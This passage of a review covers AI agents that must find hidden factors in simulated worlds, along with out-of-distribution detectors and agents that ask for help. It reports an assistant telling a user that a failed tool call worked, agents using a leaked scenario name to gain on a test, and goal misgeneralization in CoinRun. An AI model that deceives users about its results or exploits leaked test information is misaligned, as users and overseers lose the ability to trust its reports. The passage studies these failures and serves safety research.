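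The language models in these studies also had a strong hint, like those asked how many facts a puzzle lacked. CriticAL's prompt is to criticise a statistical model described as a colleague's. People who ask for an analysis don't usually give this hint.

*Why can't Epidemiology be automated (yet)?* (2025) describes a language model noticing a problem it wasn't asked to look for. The researchers simulated data in which birth weight and adult body mass index were associated in opposite directions for men and women. They asked several language models to write a paper with results "adjusted by sex", which would normally produce one combined estimate and could hide the difference. OpenAI's o3 reported that the direction differed by sex. This is a single success, and it was easier than finding the gardener's missing sunlight because the prompt mentioned sex and the difference was visible in the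 data when the two groups were compared.

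## Agents that must discover a hidden mechanism

The language models that criticised statistical models had to use data someone else had collected. An agent in a simulated world can run its own experiments, as the gardener needed to do. The researcher who built the world knows what the agent can't see, so they can check whether the agent found the missing factor.

### Worlds with unfamiliar physics

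*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 simulated worlds in which particles move on a plane, mostly under laws that differ from ours. In one world, attraction turns into repulsion and back on a fixed cycle. In another, a steady force pushes every particle in the same direction. In a third, some of the particles that attract others are invisible.

The agent has up to 16 rounds of experiments. In each round it releases test particles, choosing where they start, how fast they move and when to measure them. The simulator returns their positions and velocities with some random error. The agent can also propose a law and have a program fit its constants to the data. Its instructions include a warning that the laws may differ from those of our universe, but no mention of invisible particles.

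At the end, the agent submits a program that predicts how particles move, along with a short explanation of the law. On new particles, the program's average squared error must be below a tenth of the variance of their paths. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation using the researchers' marking guide, and the pass mark is 9 out of 10. An agent passes a world only if it meets both standards.

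Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 26.4 per cent of the worlds with one attempt at each and 50 per cent with five. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7 per cent with one attempt and 36.4 per cent with five. The best pass rate of about 50 per cent on the DiscoverPhysics website is therefore for five attempts. The one-attempt figure is a better guide to how useful an agent would be in real research, where nobody has an answer key to show which of five answers is right.

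GPT-5.5 predicted the particles' paths more accurately than Opus 4.7, but its explanations scored slightly lower. After four rounds, further experiments improved GPT-5.5's predictions but did not significantly improve its explanations, while Opus 4.7 kept improving at both. Wiemann and colleagues think that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants.

The choice of experiment can determine whether an agent sees any sign of a missing factor. In the world where attraction periodically reverses, one run of Opus 4.7 tracked particles for a long time, saw their velocities swing back and forth, and worked out the cycle. Another run measured them only over very short times, during which the force hardly changes, and concluded that the force was an ordinary, constant attraction. It then chose even shorter times for its next experiments, which couldn't reveal the mistake.

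### Ten invisible particles

One of the hardest worlds contains 20 visible particles and 10 invisible ones, which attract with a force inversely proportional to distance. The agent can release five probes, which are attracted but exert no attraction themselves.

Suppose, for simplicity, that all 30 particles attract equally strongly. All 30 pull on a distant probe, so an agent that knows of only 20 will conclude that each is one and a half times as strong as it really is. This resembles the gardener's mistake of crediting water with the effect of the sun, but here the agent can test its conclusion. A probe close to a visible particle will accelerate less than the agent's law predicts, and one close to an invisible particle will accelerate towards an apparently empty spot. If probes released all around that spot move towards it more strongly than the visible particles can explain, something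 there must be attracting them.

Neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 proposed invisible particles in any run. Opus 4.7 made the visible particles stronger to match the pull at long range. In one run, it measured an acceleration 6.7 times as large as the visible particles could produce, and attributed the excess to measurement noise and chaotic close encounters. In one run, GPT-5.5 concluded that the visible particles swing around the centre as if on springs, and that a separate force also pulls the probes towards the centre. Its predictions were far off, and its explanation scored 2 out of 10.

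The astronomers who studied Uranus had to choose between positing an unseen body and changing the law of gravity. In this world, both language models changed the law. GPT-5.5's central force suggests that the model noticed a pull the visible particles couldn't explain, but attributed it to the wrong cause.

A system can also find the right explanation and reject it. In a world where the visible particles differ in strength and some repel, Opus 4.7 worked out in two runs that the particles differed, then dismissed this as overfitting (fitting a pattern to random noise). Overfitting is a reasonable worry with noisy data, but the agent could have tested the idea by releasing a probe next to a single isolated particle, and neither language model did this.

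Agents also failed for reasons other than overlooking something. Wiemann and colleagues had Opus 4.7 identify the main cause of failure in the 50 public-world runs where its own predictions or GPT-5.5's were too inaccurate. Of GPT-5.5's 20 failures, nine came mainly from never considering the right kind of law, and eight from numerical trouble when particles passed close to each other. The most common cause of Opus 4.7's 30 failures, accounting for eight, was experiments that couldn't distinguish between rival laws. These counts are only a rough guide, because a language model classified the failures, including its own, and gave each run only one main cause.

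### Why surviving drones have damaged antennas

Invisible particles at least affect the probes that an agent releases, but in *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) the data also give a misleading picture. Agents design drones by deciding how much protection to give each of seven parts, including the engine, wings and antenna. An agent can use up to 200 drones in at most ten test flights. It learns how many came back but can inspect only the ones that did. It then submits a final design, and the simulator flies 1,000 drones to measure how many survive.

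In the scenarios that Chen and colleagues call the antenna trap, bad weather can break a drone's antenna. A working antenna gives off signals that help the enemy find the drone, so drones with broken antennas are more likely to return. Suppose that storms break the antennas of 50 drones out of 100, and that 40 of those 50 return, compared with 20 of the 50 whose antennas still work. If the agent made the antennas unbreakable, only 40 drones in 100 would return, compared with 80 if it left them so weak that they all broke. But two thirds of the 60 survivors have a broken antenna, which makes the antennas look like a weakness to fix.

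A second family of scenarios has a hidden confounder. Electromagnetic interference destroys drones and also varies with altitude, so altitude appears to affect survival when it doesn't.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 language models on 14 scenarios from the two families. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 68.0 per cent survival. The best possible designs would achieve 78 to 85 per cent, depending on the scenario, while designs chosen at random achieved 52.0 per cent. When the researchers gave agents a balanced sample instead of the biased one, average survival rose from 63.8 to 72.5 per cent. This is good evidence that the missing drones misled the agents, because the task was otherwise the same.

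The agents' explanations were much worse than their designs. Three language models graded each agent's report, and only 5 to 7 per cent of sessions received credit for causal reasoning. Chen and colleagues also report that 87 to 92 per cent of sessions scored zero on each of the causal criteria, which would instead leave 8 to 13 per cent with some credit. Two sessions in the altitude scenarios reached nearly the best possible survival rate but scored zero for causal reasoning, apparently having found a good design by trial and error.

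Some agents found a good design and then abandoned it. In 9.7 per cent of 504 antenna-trap sessions, the agent tried an antenna protection of 5 or less, the correct range for these scenarios, but submitted a design with 10 or more. In one session, 70 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's drones survived with a setting of 5, but it still submitted 10.

The small number of test drones may explain part of this. An agent that divides 200 drones equally among ten flights has 20 for each, so a design with a true survival rate of 70 per cent will often appear to have one of 60 or 80. The best possible rates come from the simulator's equations, which no agent sees, and even a good statistician might fall short of them with 200 drones. The study didn't include human participants, so it can't show how close a careful person would have come to those rates.

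In early runs, some agents found the scenario's internal name in the simulator's interface. One name contained the words "trap" and "env_shift", and the agent correctly concluded that conditions would change before the final flight. Survival was 18.5 percentage points higher on average in the affected trials, which suggests that agents can use a clue about what is missing. However, GLM-5.1's survival rate with the leak was 94 per cent, higher than any design should achieve, so better designs can't fully explain the increase. Chen and colleagues fixed the leak before collecting their main results.

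### When no experiment can give the answer

An agent may also fail because its experiments can't reveal what it has been asked to find. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes a program that checks for this. It takes the agent's current model, changes the unknown constants slightly and calculates how the predicted measurements change. If changing several constants together leaves every prediction the same, the data can't determine the value of each one. The program then checks whether this is true of every experiment the agent is allowed to run.

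One of their examples is a standard model of a drug taken by mouth. The concentration in the blood t hours after a dose D is

y = FDkₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where F is the fraction of the dose that reaches the blood, V is the volume the drug spreads through, and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and removes it. F and V appear only as the ratio F/V. A patient who absorbs 60 per cent of the dose into 30 litres will have exactly the same blood concentrations as one who absorbs 30 per cent into 15 litres. Taking blood four times as often doesn't help, but injecting a dose into a vein does, because all of it then reaches the blood and F is 1.

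When an agent stops making progress, the program gives one of three verdicts:

- The data are sufficient to determine the model's constants, so the agent should keep searching for a better answer.
- The data are insufficient, but another experiment of the same kind would help. For a model of a harvested population, for example, the agent should start with a different population size.
- No experiment of this kind can help. The agent should try another kind, such as an injection, or report only what it can measure, such as F/V.

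Shetty and Braga-Neto used this method to check the marking guides for the 11 public worlds of DiscoverPhysics. In two of them, the guide gives top marks only to explanations that describe the force using a "fractional operator", and lower marks to those that call it a power law. But these are two descriptions of the same force, which is proportional to

1 / r^(3 − 2α)

where α is the order of the fractional operator. In one of the worlds α is 0.5, so the force is simply proportional to 1/r², and no experiment could show that one description is better than the other.

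In one example from Wiemann and colleagues, Qwen3.5's answer gave an inverse-square law for the force in this world, and its predictions of the particles' paths were almost perfect. Its explanation scored 5 out of 10, partly because it omitted the marking guide's claim that the force weakens unusually slowly with distance. Shetty and Braga-Neto point out that this claim is wrong, since 1/r² falls faster than the 1/r of ordinary gravity in two dimensions.

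They then searched the leaderboard, which by then covered 13 language models, for every case in which a model had predicted the paths in a world accurately. In the two worlds with the impossible distinction, the model's explanation fell short of the pass mark in all 15 cases. In the worlds where ordinary experiments are enough, it fell short in five of nine. If the cases were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time, but they aren't entirely independent, because the same language models appear in both groups.

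The faulty marking changes the headline result only slightly. Opus 4.7 passed 11 of the 22 worlds in five attempts. Without the two faulty worlds, that would be at most 11 of 20, or 55 per cent. The audit didn't cover the 11 private worlds.

No model on the leaderboard averaged more than 0.56 out of 1 for its explanations of the world with invisible particles. Shetty and Braga-Neto attribute the low scores to the agents' ability, because they found that ordinary experiments in that world can distinguish hidden particles from stronger visible ones.

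The world with an extra dimension can also be solved, but only with the right experiment. At distances much smaller than the extra dimension, the force can spread in three directions and falls as 1/r². At larger distances it spreads in only two and falls as 1/r. An agent that measures in only one of these ranges will find one simple law and see no reason to doubt it. Only five of the 65 allowed experiments that Shetty and Braga-Neto checked could determine the size of the extra dimension accurately enough for full marks.

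### What such a check can miss

Shetty and Braga-Neto acknowledge several limits. The program's verdict that no experiment can help is reliable only if the allowed experiments were described correctly. The verdict is a proof only if the model is an explicit formula. For other simulators, it is evidence from a sample of experiments. The program also considers only small changes to the constants, so it can miss a very different set of constants that fits equally well. In the drug model, for example, swapping the absorption and removal rates and adjusting F gives exactly the same curve, but the program doesn't detect this.

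Like any analysis of a model's parameters, the program also takes the list of variables as given. For the gardener's equation, it would return the first verdict and an instruction to keep searching, although she could never discover the role of the sun from her two columns.

Shetty and Braga-Neto also tested agents in a simulated world of their own, where two bodies have hidden charges that affect how they move. Some agents saw only one pair of bodies, while others saw several pairs with different charges and had extra tools for fitting the data. Agents in the second group recognised that the bodies had a hidden property in all eight runs, compared with one of eight in the first group. However, the second group was told that the systems differed in one unobserved property and was given symbols for it, so Shetty and Braga-Neto don't treat the result as evidence of unprompted discovery.

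### Results that don't change an agent's mind

An agent can run the right experiment and still ignore the result, as Opus 4.7 did when it dismissed the 6.7-fold acceleration. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight scientific fields. In one task, agents had to identify the metals dissolved in a liquid by adding chemicals and watching the reaction.

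A review of the written reasoning from a sample of the runs found that the agent obtained evidence but did not use it in 68 per cent of them. In 71 per cent it never revised a belief, and in just 26 per cent it changed its mind because a result contradicted its hypothesis.

These figures come from runs of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which are now old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the runs, including its own, though it agreed with human annotators 95.7 per cent of the time on 25 runs. The 26 per cent is a share of all the sampled runs, including any in which no result contradicted the agent's hypothesis. Some evidence is also safe to ignore. Agents left evidence unused in 82 per cent of runs on tasks with a fixed procedure, where they had little need to change their minds, but they also did so in 60 per cent of runs on tasks that required them to test hypotheses.

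The researchers also gave some agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to improve results on tasks with a fixed procedure. On tasks that involved identifying dissolved metals or working out the structure of molecules, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

Newer systems have a related problem. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested whether agents' answers depend on the data they analyse. It used 18 multiple-choice questions that can be answered from data on individual cells, ten of them about particular genes. For each question, one altered version of the data removed the evidence for the correct answer, and another reversed it to support a different option. An answer counts as evidence-grounded if it is correct with the original data, changes or comes with a warning when the evidence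 is missing, and switches to the new option when the evidence is reversed.

| Share of runs (%) | Correct with the data | Correct without any data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |

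The three Claude models averaged 95 per cent by the usual measure but 41 per cent when their answers had to depend on the evidence. Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate but had the highest evidence-grounded score, partly because it often changed its answer without saying that the evidence was missing.

Zhang and Li asked an agent which gene identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The answer is PECAM1, but they had deleted that gene from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". In 35 per cent of the Claude runs with missing evidence, the agent stated that the data couldn't settle the question, and in 84 per cent of those it still gave the original answer.

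A biologist might also choose PECAM1, and Zhang and Li accept that a scientist might distrust data that contradict known biology. However, most of the runs that kept the original answer after the evidence was reversed never mentioned a conflict, so a reader would think the data supported that answer. The multiple-choice format also encouraged guessing. Adding an option for insufficient data made the Claude agents less than half as likely to choose the original answer when the evidence was missing, and didn't change their accuracy when it was present.

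To find out whether prior knowledge was the cause, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in the ten questions about genes. On those ten, the share of Claude runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 per cent. The agents could therefore analyse the data well enough. Prior knowledge is useful for thinking of a missing factor such as sunlight, but in these tests it often kept agents from accepting what the data showed. The tests used only eighteen questions from one area of biology, so they can't show how common this problem is elsewhere.

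### Formulas that fit but leave something out

An agent that does follow its data can still infer the wrong law. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14 language models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on SciLaws-Bench, a set of 118 problems from current research.

In the first part, each model proposes a formula for existing scientific data. The researchers score how well the formula predicts data the model hasn't seen and, separately, whether it meets scientific requirements taken from published papers. They then compared pairs of models' formulas for the same problem that differed in fit. The better-fitting formula met more requirements in only 53.6 per cent of comparisons, counting ties as half, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. When the difference in fit was large, the figure rose to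 66.4 per cent.

In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula included a resonance (a peak at a particular energy) that doesn't exist. The gardener who added x² to her equation made a similar mistake, because the term improved the fit but represented nothing real.

The second part tests something closer to noticing an omission. The researchers add a new term to a published law, such as one for the energy that earthquake waves lose as they travel through rock, and build a simulator that follows the altered law. The agent chooses which measurements to request and has to work out the whole formula. If it returns the published law, it has left out the new term.

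Agents usually recovered the published form of a law but rarely the complete altered version. The 14 language models recovered at least the published form in 92 per cent of cases when all of them could write it down from memory, and in 61 per cent when none could. They recovered the complete altered law in only 12 to 13 per cent of cases, whether or not they knew the original. In a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, all 14 models recovered the textbook law and none found the researchers' addition.

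GPT-6 did much better than average, recovering the complete law in 42 per cent of the problems and in 39 per cent of those where no model knew the published formula, so its success doesn't seem to depend much on memory. The task is still easier than finding the invisible particles or the gardener's sun, because the agents know which quantities they can vary and only need to find how the result depends on them.

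## Detecting unfamiliar situations, and what to do next

The agents in these simulated worlds could run experiments to look for a missing factor. A system that only labels photographs or forecasts growth can't do that, but engineers can give it an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs that are unlike the system's training data. The detector doesn't identify what is missing, but it can prompt the system to stop or ask for help before making a mistake.

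### A score and a threshold

The detector computes a score for each input and raises an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. Designers can set the threshold using familiar data, for example so that one familiar input in a hundred causes a false alarm.

One of the simplest scores is the maximum softmax probability, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in a paper published in 2017. A classifier computes a number for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. If a network that sorts cats from dogs computes 4 for cat and 1 for dog, the probability of a cat is

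e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) = 0.95

If the numbers for another photograph are 1.2 and 1.0, the higher probability is only 0.55. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the second photograph but not the first.

Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each measurement normally varies and which measurements go together. Suppose apples weigh 150 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 25, and are 7 centimetres wide on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation between weight and width is 0.8. If an object is a standard deviations from the average weight and b from the average width, the squared distance is

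d² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36

An apple of 175 grams and 7.5 centimetres is one standard deviation above average on both, so its d² is 1.1. An object of 175 grams and 6.5 centimetres has a d² of 10. If weight and width are normally distributed, only 1 per cent of apples have a d² above 9.2. A detector with that threshold would therefore flag the object, although neither its weight nor its width is unusual. With a neural network, the detector usually measures the distance between features, the numbers the network computes just before it chooses a class.

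Researchers often compare detectors by their AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### When the inputs look the same

A new situation can differ in its inputs or in how those inputs relate to the outcome. If the gardener gives her plants ten litres a week after never giving more than three, the inputs have changed. If she moves to a garden where well-watered plants get less sun, she may give the same amounts of water, but they now predict growth differently.

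A detector that sees only the inputs can't notice the second change. Let p(x) be the distribution of inputs, s(x) the score and t the threshold. The alarm rate is

P(alarm) = ∫ 1[s(x) > t] p(x) dx

where 1[s(x) > t] is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. Neither the outcome y nor the omitted factor z appears in this formula. If z changes but p(x) doesn't, the alarm rate therefore stays the same. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent will still raise an alarm 1 per cent of the time, however wrong the predictions have become. A better score doesn't help, because the proof works for any s. Nor does looking at thousands of inputs together, as long as their joint distribution is unchanged.

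The slope was 3.5 in the gardener's own garden, where sunny beds got more water, and 0.5 in her neighbour's, where shaded beds did. Suppose she uses her own slope to predict growth in her neighbour's garden, and water has the same distribution in both. For a plant that gets two litres more than average, her prediction will be six centimetres too high. If x and u both have a standard deviation of 1, her mean squared error doubles from 9 to 18, but the alarm rate doesn't change.

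She could detect the change by also measuring growth. Twenty plants would probably be enough to show that the slope had changed, since the standard error would be about 0.7 and the difference is 3, but she would have to wait a month for them to grow. She could find out sooner if she thought to record sunlight. If the data were normally distributed with the same averages in both gardens, a Mahalanobis detector that flags 1 per cent of her own plants would flag about 7 per cent of her neighbour's.

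### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Detectors often struggle even when the inputs do change. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this happens because most detectors rely on a classifier trained only on familiar classes. The classifier's features can show whether an input is unusual in the ways that matter for telling those classes apart, and its probabilities can show whether the choice among them is uncertain. Neither directly shows whether the input comes from a different distribution.

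In one experiment, a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped almost completely. A Mahalanobis detector based on those features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Even if the features contain the difference, the detector may not use the right ones. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and the best choice for one set of images made the detector worse on others.

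A classifier's probabilities can be a misleading guide to whether an image is familiar. The classifier can be unsure how to label a familiar photograph because it shows several objects, yet confidently label an unfamiliar striped texture. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images. On average, detectors based on the classifiers' outputs also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images.

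They also examined several proposed remedies. One is to add an "anything else" class and train it on examples. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", could put bottles and cans in that class but not hamsters and mice. Another is to train the classifier to be unsure about a varied set of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most tests but reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on altered versions of familiar images, such as noisy ones. Larger networks do better, but even the largest one tested, which had trained on images from across the internet, made errors on similar-looking classes. Li and colleagues think no detector using that network's features could avoid these errors.

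A model of the familiar data alone isn't enough either. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar and unfamiliar values follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 2 respectively. A detector that uses the exact familiar distribution to flag improbable values gives −2 and 2 the same score, and its AUROC is about 0.86. Treating higher values as more suspicious gives 0.92, but only someone who knows that unfamiliar values tend to be higher would choose that rule.

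By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), so building a detector requires some assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like. Zhang and Wischik argued for ratios of this kind in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites theorems showing that, without restrictive assumptions, no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general.

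Some reported failures, however, come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector that had an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing, because the class of documents it was supposed to find unfamiliar was in its training data. When Balachandran removed that class and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. But correcting the test didn't remove the problem that Li and colleagues describe. In 19 sound tests, a classifier that had seen labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs had an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

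A detector can be useful even if it doesn't measure exactly what we want to know. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, using guard models, which are classifiers that look for unsafe behaviour in a language model's conversations. They left seven kinds of misbehaviour out of the training data. In one example, every tool call in the training data succeeds, but in the test a call fails and the assistant tells the user that it worked. The guard model missed the deception, while an out-of-distribution detector flagged the unfamiliar error message. Combining guard models with two such detectors raised the share of misbehaviour caught from 39 to 45 per cent, a bigger improvement than using a guard model 20 times larger.

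An unfamiliar input can also be harmless, so the benchmark includes ordinary conversations translated into Swahili. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag these, although translation doesn't make them unsafe.

### Omitted variables in language models

Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) apply the idea of omitted-variable bias to language models in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*. They want to predict how well a language model will do on new texts when only the old ones have correct answers attached. The omitted information may be outside the text, such as who wrote it, or in the text but missing from the representation, the list of numbers the model uses to stand for the text.

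A standard method gives old texts more weight if they resemble the new ones. If long reviews make up 20 per cent of the old data and 60 per cent of the new, each long review counts three times and each short one counts half. This works only if the known features capture every relevant difference. Lin and colleagues assume that outcomes depend on the full set of factors in the same way in both datasets. The two gardens meet this condition, because water and sun have the same effects in both and only the link between them differs.

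The omitted factors can make the estimated loss, a measure of how wrong the language model's answers are, too high or too low by at most

ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Here σ is the typical error in predicting the loss from the known features, and ν is larger when the weights are more uneven. Both can be calculated from the data. C_Y measures how much the omitted factors would improve the prediction of the loss, C_D measures how much they would change the weights, and ρ measures how closely these two effects are correlated. C_Y, C_D and ρ are unknown, so someone has to choose plausible values for them, as in a sensitivity analysis for a hidden confounder.

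For the reviews, ν² is 0.2 × 3² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 2, so ν is about 1.41. If the estimated error rate on the new reviews is 20 per cent, σ is 0.4, C_Y is 0.3, C_D is 0.4 and ρ is 1, the formula gives 0.068. The true error rate could therefore be nearly 27 per cent.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4.1's answers to competition maths problems. They expected the model to have seen the original problems in training, so they used altered versions as the new data. Some alterations changed only surface details, such as the numbers, while others changed the reasoning required. The standard method predicted better results than GPT-4.1 achieved on both kinds, and its error was larger where the reasoning had changed. The worst-case estimate matched the true result once the researchers assumed strong enough omitted factors. However, a match was certain at some strength, because the standard estimate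 was too optimistic and the allowance for omitted factors can grow without limit, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have chosen the right strength in advance.

The same experiment shows that a representation can lose information. Lin and colleagues repeated the calculation with representations from several simpler language tools, including the older language model BERT. Most of these showed almost no difference between the original problems and those that required new reasoning, while GPT-4.1's representation showed a clear difference. A detector using the simpler representations would probably have missed the change, although a person could see it by reading the problems.

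They also trained models to do well in the worst case. In one test, they calculated the outcome from ten known features of product reviews and hid some of them during training. The more the hidden features mattered, the more their method improved on the standard one. On two real datasets, a moderate allowance for omitted factors improved results and a large one made them worse. The best value of ρ × C_Y × C_D was about 0.8 for judging the emotional tone of sentences but 0.06 for detecting hate speech, so the right allowance for one task could be far too cautious for another. These training experiments used simple linear models, so they don't show how well the method would train a large language model.

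### The coin at the right wall

An AI system can also learn the wrong goal because a factor never varied in training. In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents skilfully avoided the obstacles, ran past the coin and stopped at the right wall. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, like counting red objects and counting cubes in Armstrong's example of model splintering.

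More varied training helps. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last 20 per cent of the level was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. But designers can only vary factors they have thought of.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. The mentor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. When the first agent was unsure which action to take, or when a separate detector flagged the scene as unusual, it asked for help and the mentor chose the first agent's next action.

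Asking for help improved the results, but the agent that used its own uncertainty to decide when to ask asked at the wrong time. It rarely asked when it got to the coin, and mostly asked after reaching the right wall, where its training levels had always ended. None of the methods clearly beat an agent that asked just as often but at random moments.

To find out why, the researchers trained two programs on the changed levels to decide when the agent should ask. One received the game's image and learned to ask only when the coin was visible. The other received only the agent's internal features, and asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1 per cent of the time) than when it wasn't (13.4 per cent). It mostly asked near ledges, which was a good strategy because many coins were on them. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably didn't represent the coin at all, in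 which case no detector that relied on them could pick up a misplaced coin.

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who worked on that study, describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues. This time, once the agent asked for help, the mentor took over for the rest of the level. The two best methods were simple. One asked for help when the agent's most probable action had a low probability, and the other asked with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated detectors did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to ask.

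Asking for help with a fixed probability at each step works like a loose time limit. If the probability is 1 per cent, the agent has a 39 per cent chance of asking within 50 steps and an 87 per cent chance within 200. An agent that finds the coin quickly will probably finish alone, while one stuck at the wall will probably get help. Plaut points out that this works only because going to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, help would often come too late.

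*CoinRun* (2023) reports another approach, in which an agent kept learning on the changed levels without reward information and went for the coin. The designers wanted this, but the training levels fitted the other goal equally well. Where a wrong guess could do serious harm, it would be safer for the agent to ask which goal is intended.

### What a language model's probabilities reveal

A language model also computes probabilities for its possible answers, and a low probability might reveal a problem. In a 2025 study, Plaut reports results for 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent are right 80 per cent of the time. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, were well calibrated, but models with further training for chat were not. More capable chat models were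 no better calibrated than weaker ones.

However, chat models' probabilities still helped to predict which answers were right, especially in more capable models. In Plaut's illustration, a model might give every right answer a probability of 90 per cent and every wrong one 80 per cent. It would be badly calibrated, but anyone who knew the pattern could identify every mistake. Someone who wants to use a chat model's probabilities to flag likely mistakes should therefore set the threshold using questions with known answers, rather than assume the probabilities are accurate.

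These results cover multiple-choice questions in which one option is right. An omitted condition can make a model both wrong and confident. For example, Qwen3-32B gave walking to a car wash ten metres away a probability of more than 99 per cent, so a check for low probabilities would not have flagged the answer.

### Asking before an irreparable mistake

If a system detects an unfamiliar situation, it has to decide what to do. Plaut gives the example of a coffee-making robot that has only worked on a clear counter and now finds a vase in the way. The robot can't tell from its training whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Acting cautiously gives it time to find out, and asking a person can settle the question.

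Many learning algorithms try every action to learn what it does, which is dangerous if a mistake can't be repaired. Plaut gives the example of two actions, one of which leads to a reward of 1 on every later step and the other to a reward of 0 forever. An agent that has to learn by trial and error can't tell which is which before making an irreversible choice.

Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent can avoid this problem if it has a mentor who shows it what to do when it asks. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks for help when its situation is too different from those it has seen. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, but less reliably as the situations become less alike. It also assumes that the agent can measure this similarity perfectly, and that the set of strategies it is learning from isn't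 too complex.

Under these assumptions, the number of questions the agent asks and its regret (the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's) both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. The agent therefore needs help less and less often while doing almost as well as the mentor. If the number of questions grew like √T, for example, the agent would ask 100 in its first 10,000 steps and 1,000 in its first million. In the example with two actions, a wrong choice loses the agent a point on every later step, so it can meet the regret guarantee only if its chance of choosing wrongly falls towards zero as T grows.

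The guarantee doesn't cover a factor missing from the agent's description of its situation. Suppose a surgical robot treats two patients with identical records, but one takes a blood thinner that nobody wrote down. The robot measures no difference between them, so it has no reason to ask for help, even though the right action may differ. The theorem is still true, but its assumption that similar situations call for similar actions fails here. Plaut acknowledges that perfect measurement of similarity is unrealistic and suggests studying agents with noisy detectors.

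Liaw and Plaut proved a similar result in 2026 for an agent that has no mentor but can fall back on a safe action with a reward of 0. In situations close enough to its training, the agent tries its usual behaviour unless it has enough evidence that the results there are bad. In situations far from its training, it always takes the safe action. The longer the agent will be in use, the wider the range of situations it explores. The proof requires that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar, which rules out sudden drops, and that each situation is drawn independently from the same distribution.

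### How often to ask

Asking for help costs the helper time, so its benefits depend on how often a system asks. *ENCP* (2026) tested an agent that follows written directions through simulated buildings and asks for help when too many next moves seem plausible:

| Share of decisions on which the agent asks (%) | Routes completed successfully (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2 |
| 6.4 | 76.9 |
| 32.3 | 91.1 |
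| 68.7 | 98.8 |

The simulated helper knew the route and never made a mistake, so these figures are probably better than a human helper could achieve. After CoinRun, it would also be worth checking how well an agent does if it asks for help just as often but at random times.

Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) rewarded agents for asking useful questions and penalised them for unnecessary ones. Agents trained only on database tasks also became better at asking for help on software engineering tasks, and vice versa. This suggests they learned something more general than a list of the gaps in one kind of work.

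### Permission to quit

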